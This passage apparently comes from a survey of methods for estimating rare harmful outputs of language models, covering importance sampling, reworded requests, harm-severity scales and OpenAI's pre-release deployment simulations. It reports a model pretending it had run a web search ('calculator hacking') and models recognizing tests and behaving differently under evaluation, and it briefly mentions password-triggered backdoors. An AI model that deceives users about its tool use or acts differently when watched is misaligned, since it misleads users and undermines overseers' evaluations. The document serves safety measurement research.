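Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a setting in which the answer involves no chance. The model decodes greedily, so each input has one fixed next token. For a target token t and a distribution of inputs D, they estimate

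P = Pr(the greedy next token after x is t), with x drawn at random from D.

Here every query has a probability of either 0 or 1, and P is the average. Jones and colleagues instead start with a separate probability for each query and look at the highest ones. Multiplying P by the number of queries, n, gives the expected number of bad outputs, but P doesn't show whether a user could trigger one repeatedly.

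Wu and Hilton used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as strings of random English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities, then selected target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

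Importance sampling over inputs worked best. A second approach does not need to find an input that triggers the event. It splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent, and recombines them in every possible way. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. The approach was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. It could be useful when triggering inputs are nearly impossible to find, such as when a hidden password makes a model misbehave.

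The results still fall far short of an audit. Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, which no user does, and they acknowledge that a developer worried about a single output token could simply filter it out.

### The same request in other words

Users ask for the same thing in many ways, and small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 plain rewordings, without jailbreaks, of each of 309 StrongREJECT queries. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to every version. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 0.0015 for the most harmful rewording, a factor of 300 million. For another, it rose from about one in a million to 0.19.

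If users were equally likely to send the original wording or any of its 25 rewordings, the first request's average harm probability would be at least 0.0015/26, or about 0.00006. That is more than 10 million times the probability for the original wording alone, so measuring the original more precisely would hardly have improved the auditor's estimate for the request.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so these examples probably exaggerate the effect. A check with plain sampling suggests that most of the effect is real. For 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate.

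| Model | Originals with a harmful answer | Worst rewordings with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

They then used the estimates to predict the risk from unseen queries. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluated queries with a harm probability of at most τ. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the probability that at least one of them exceeds τ is

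1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of evaluated queries exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. Unlike the line fitted by Jones and colleagues, this formula cannot extrapolate beyond the worst query measured, because F(τ) is 1 above that point.

The predictions were close to the measured values, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in the evaluation set and used the rest as unseen queries. With 25 rewordings per request, the chance that a given request had none in the evaluation set is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. So nearly every "unseen" query was a new wording of a request already in the evaluation set. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same set would have tested whether the predictions work for new requests.

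### How bad the harm is

A count of harmful answers ignores how serious they are. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose multiplying the severity of a harm by the probability that the user carries it out, given the model's answer. Over a whole deployment, this would give

L = Σ E[s(Y_i) × e(Y_i)], summed over the n queries,

where Y_i is the model's answer to query i, s is its severity and e is the probability that the user acts on it successfully. If s and e are both 1 for harmful answers and s is 0 for the rest, L is simply the expected number of harmful answers.

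Chen and colleagues have no direct data on how often people act on answers, so they use the cost of acting as a proxy. A language model rates each request's severity and cost on scales that run up to 5, and a request that takes little money, skill or equipment gets a low cost. Unsafe requests from two collections of real chats had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13. The average across four safety benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, was 1.47 times as high. Benchmarks therefore contain too many requests that would be hard to act on.

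This could make a benchmark look safer than real use, because models refuse hard-to-execute requests more reliably. Among requests at severity level 3, gpt-oss-20b complied with 34.4% of the easiest to execute and none of the hardest.

Chen and colleagues' scales are better for ranking than for adding up. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, a catastrophe counts only as much as five minor harms. A cost rating isn't a probability, and the user's intent matters as much as the expense. The ratings apply to requests, so they don't distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one.

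Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, graded the answers themselves. Their four levels combine severity with likelihood:

- Negligible: the worst outcome is minor, or harm is extremely unlikely.
- Low: the worst outcome is moderate, but unlikely.
- Moderate: the worst outcome is moderate, with a real chance of happening.
- High: the worst outcome is severe, or moderate or worse harm is likely.

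The scale was applied to unsafe answers from two OpenAI models on 620 prompts related to biological risks. For GPT-5 Thinking, 3.7% of the unsafe answers were high-harm and 11.0% were moderate, a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. If both models gave unsafe answers equally often, o3 would give about three times as many moderate- or high-harm answers. The actual gap was larger because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers. A simple harm rate would have measured only the difference in how often the models gave unsafe answers.

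Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and reported the average severity for the worst 5% of prompts alongside the overall average. They argue that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the worst cases. Their model-level results give little support for this claim, because the two measures rank the 11 models identically except for one neighbouring pair. They say the scores do not estimate how often harm occurs in the real world.

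### Predicted rates against observed ones

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether audits can predict a model's behaviour after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new, unreleased model write the next answer. A language-model judge labelled the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the same judge labelled the new model's answers to real users.

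This method draws one answer per query, so it can't give a useful harm probability for any single query. It estimates the average probability over traffic, which is enough to calculate the expected number of harmful answers.

Across three releases and 20 categories, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The correlation makes the method look better than it is. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecaster who assumed that each rate would stay the same could also do well. For GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team fixed its predictions before looking at the outcomes, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average.

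The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. With GPT-5.4, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of them. Across all the releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts, which uses real queries that had made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Difficult prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but here they poorly predicted whether it would misbehave more often.

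The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 17 cases per million answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 352 per million.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer queries from its own deployment again in the test environment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test environment and the product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The changing mix of queries therefore mattered less here than the objection at the start of this section suggests. But the successive models served similar users, and a new kind of product could change the queries much more.

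Rates also varied within a single deployment. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, though system prompt updates may explain some of it. An audit on release day can therefore be out of date a few weeks later, even if the weights stay the same.

Realistic queries also help because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the real-use rate. A harm probability measured on an obvious test question, even if exact, may be a poor guide to the probability for the same request in an ordinary conversation.

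Outside auditors cannot see private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the estimated direction of change between models was correct 63.9% of the time. According to OpenAI, a sample of this size is likely to catch only behaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003% of answers.

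These comparisons measured part of the link between audits and deployment, but only for fairly common misbehaviour as one company's judge defines it. The same judge produced both the predicted and observed rates, so its mistakes could appear in both and go unnoticed. The data also exclude business customers and developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and nobody measured whether users acted on the answers.

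For rare catastrophic harm, the link has been argued for but not yet measured. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which would apply importance sampling to queries as well as answers. They did not test this or compare fixed-answer scores with the rates observed after release.
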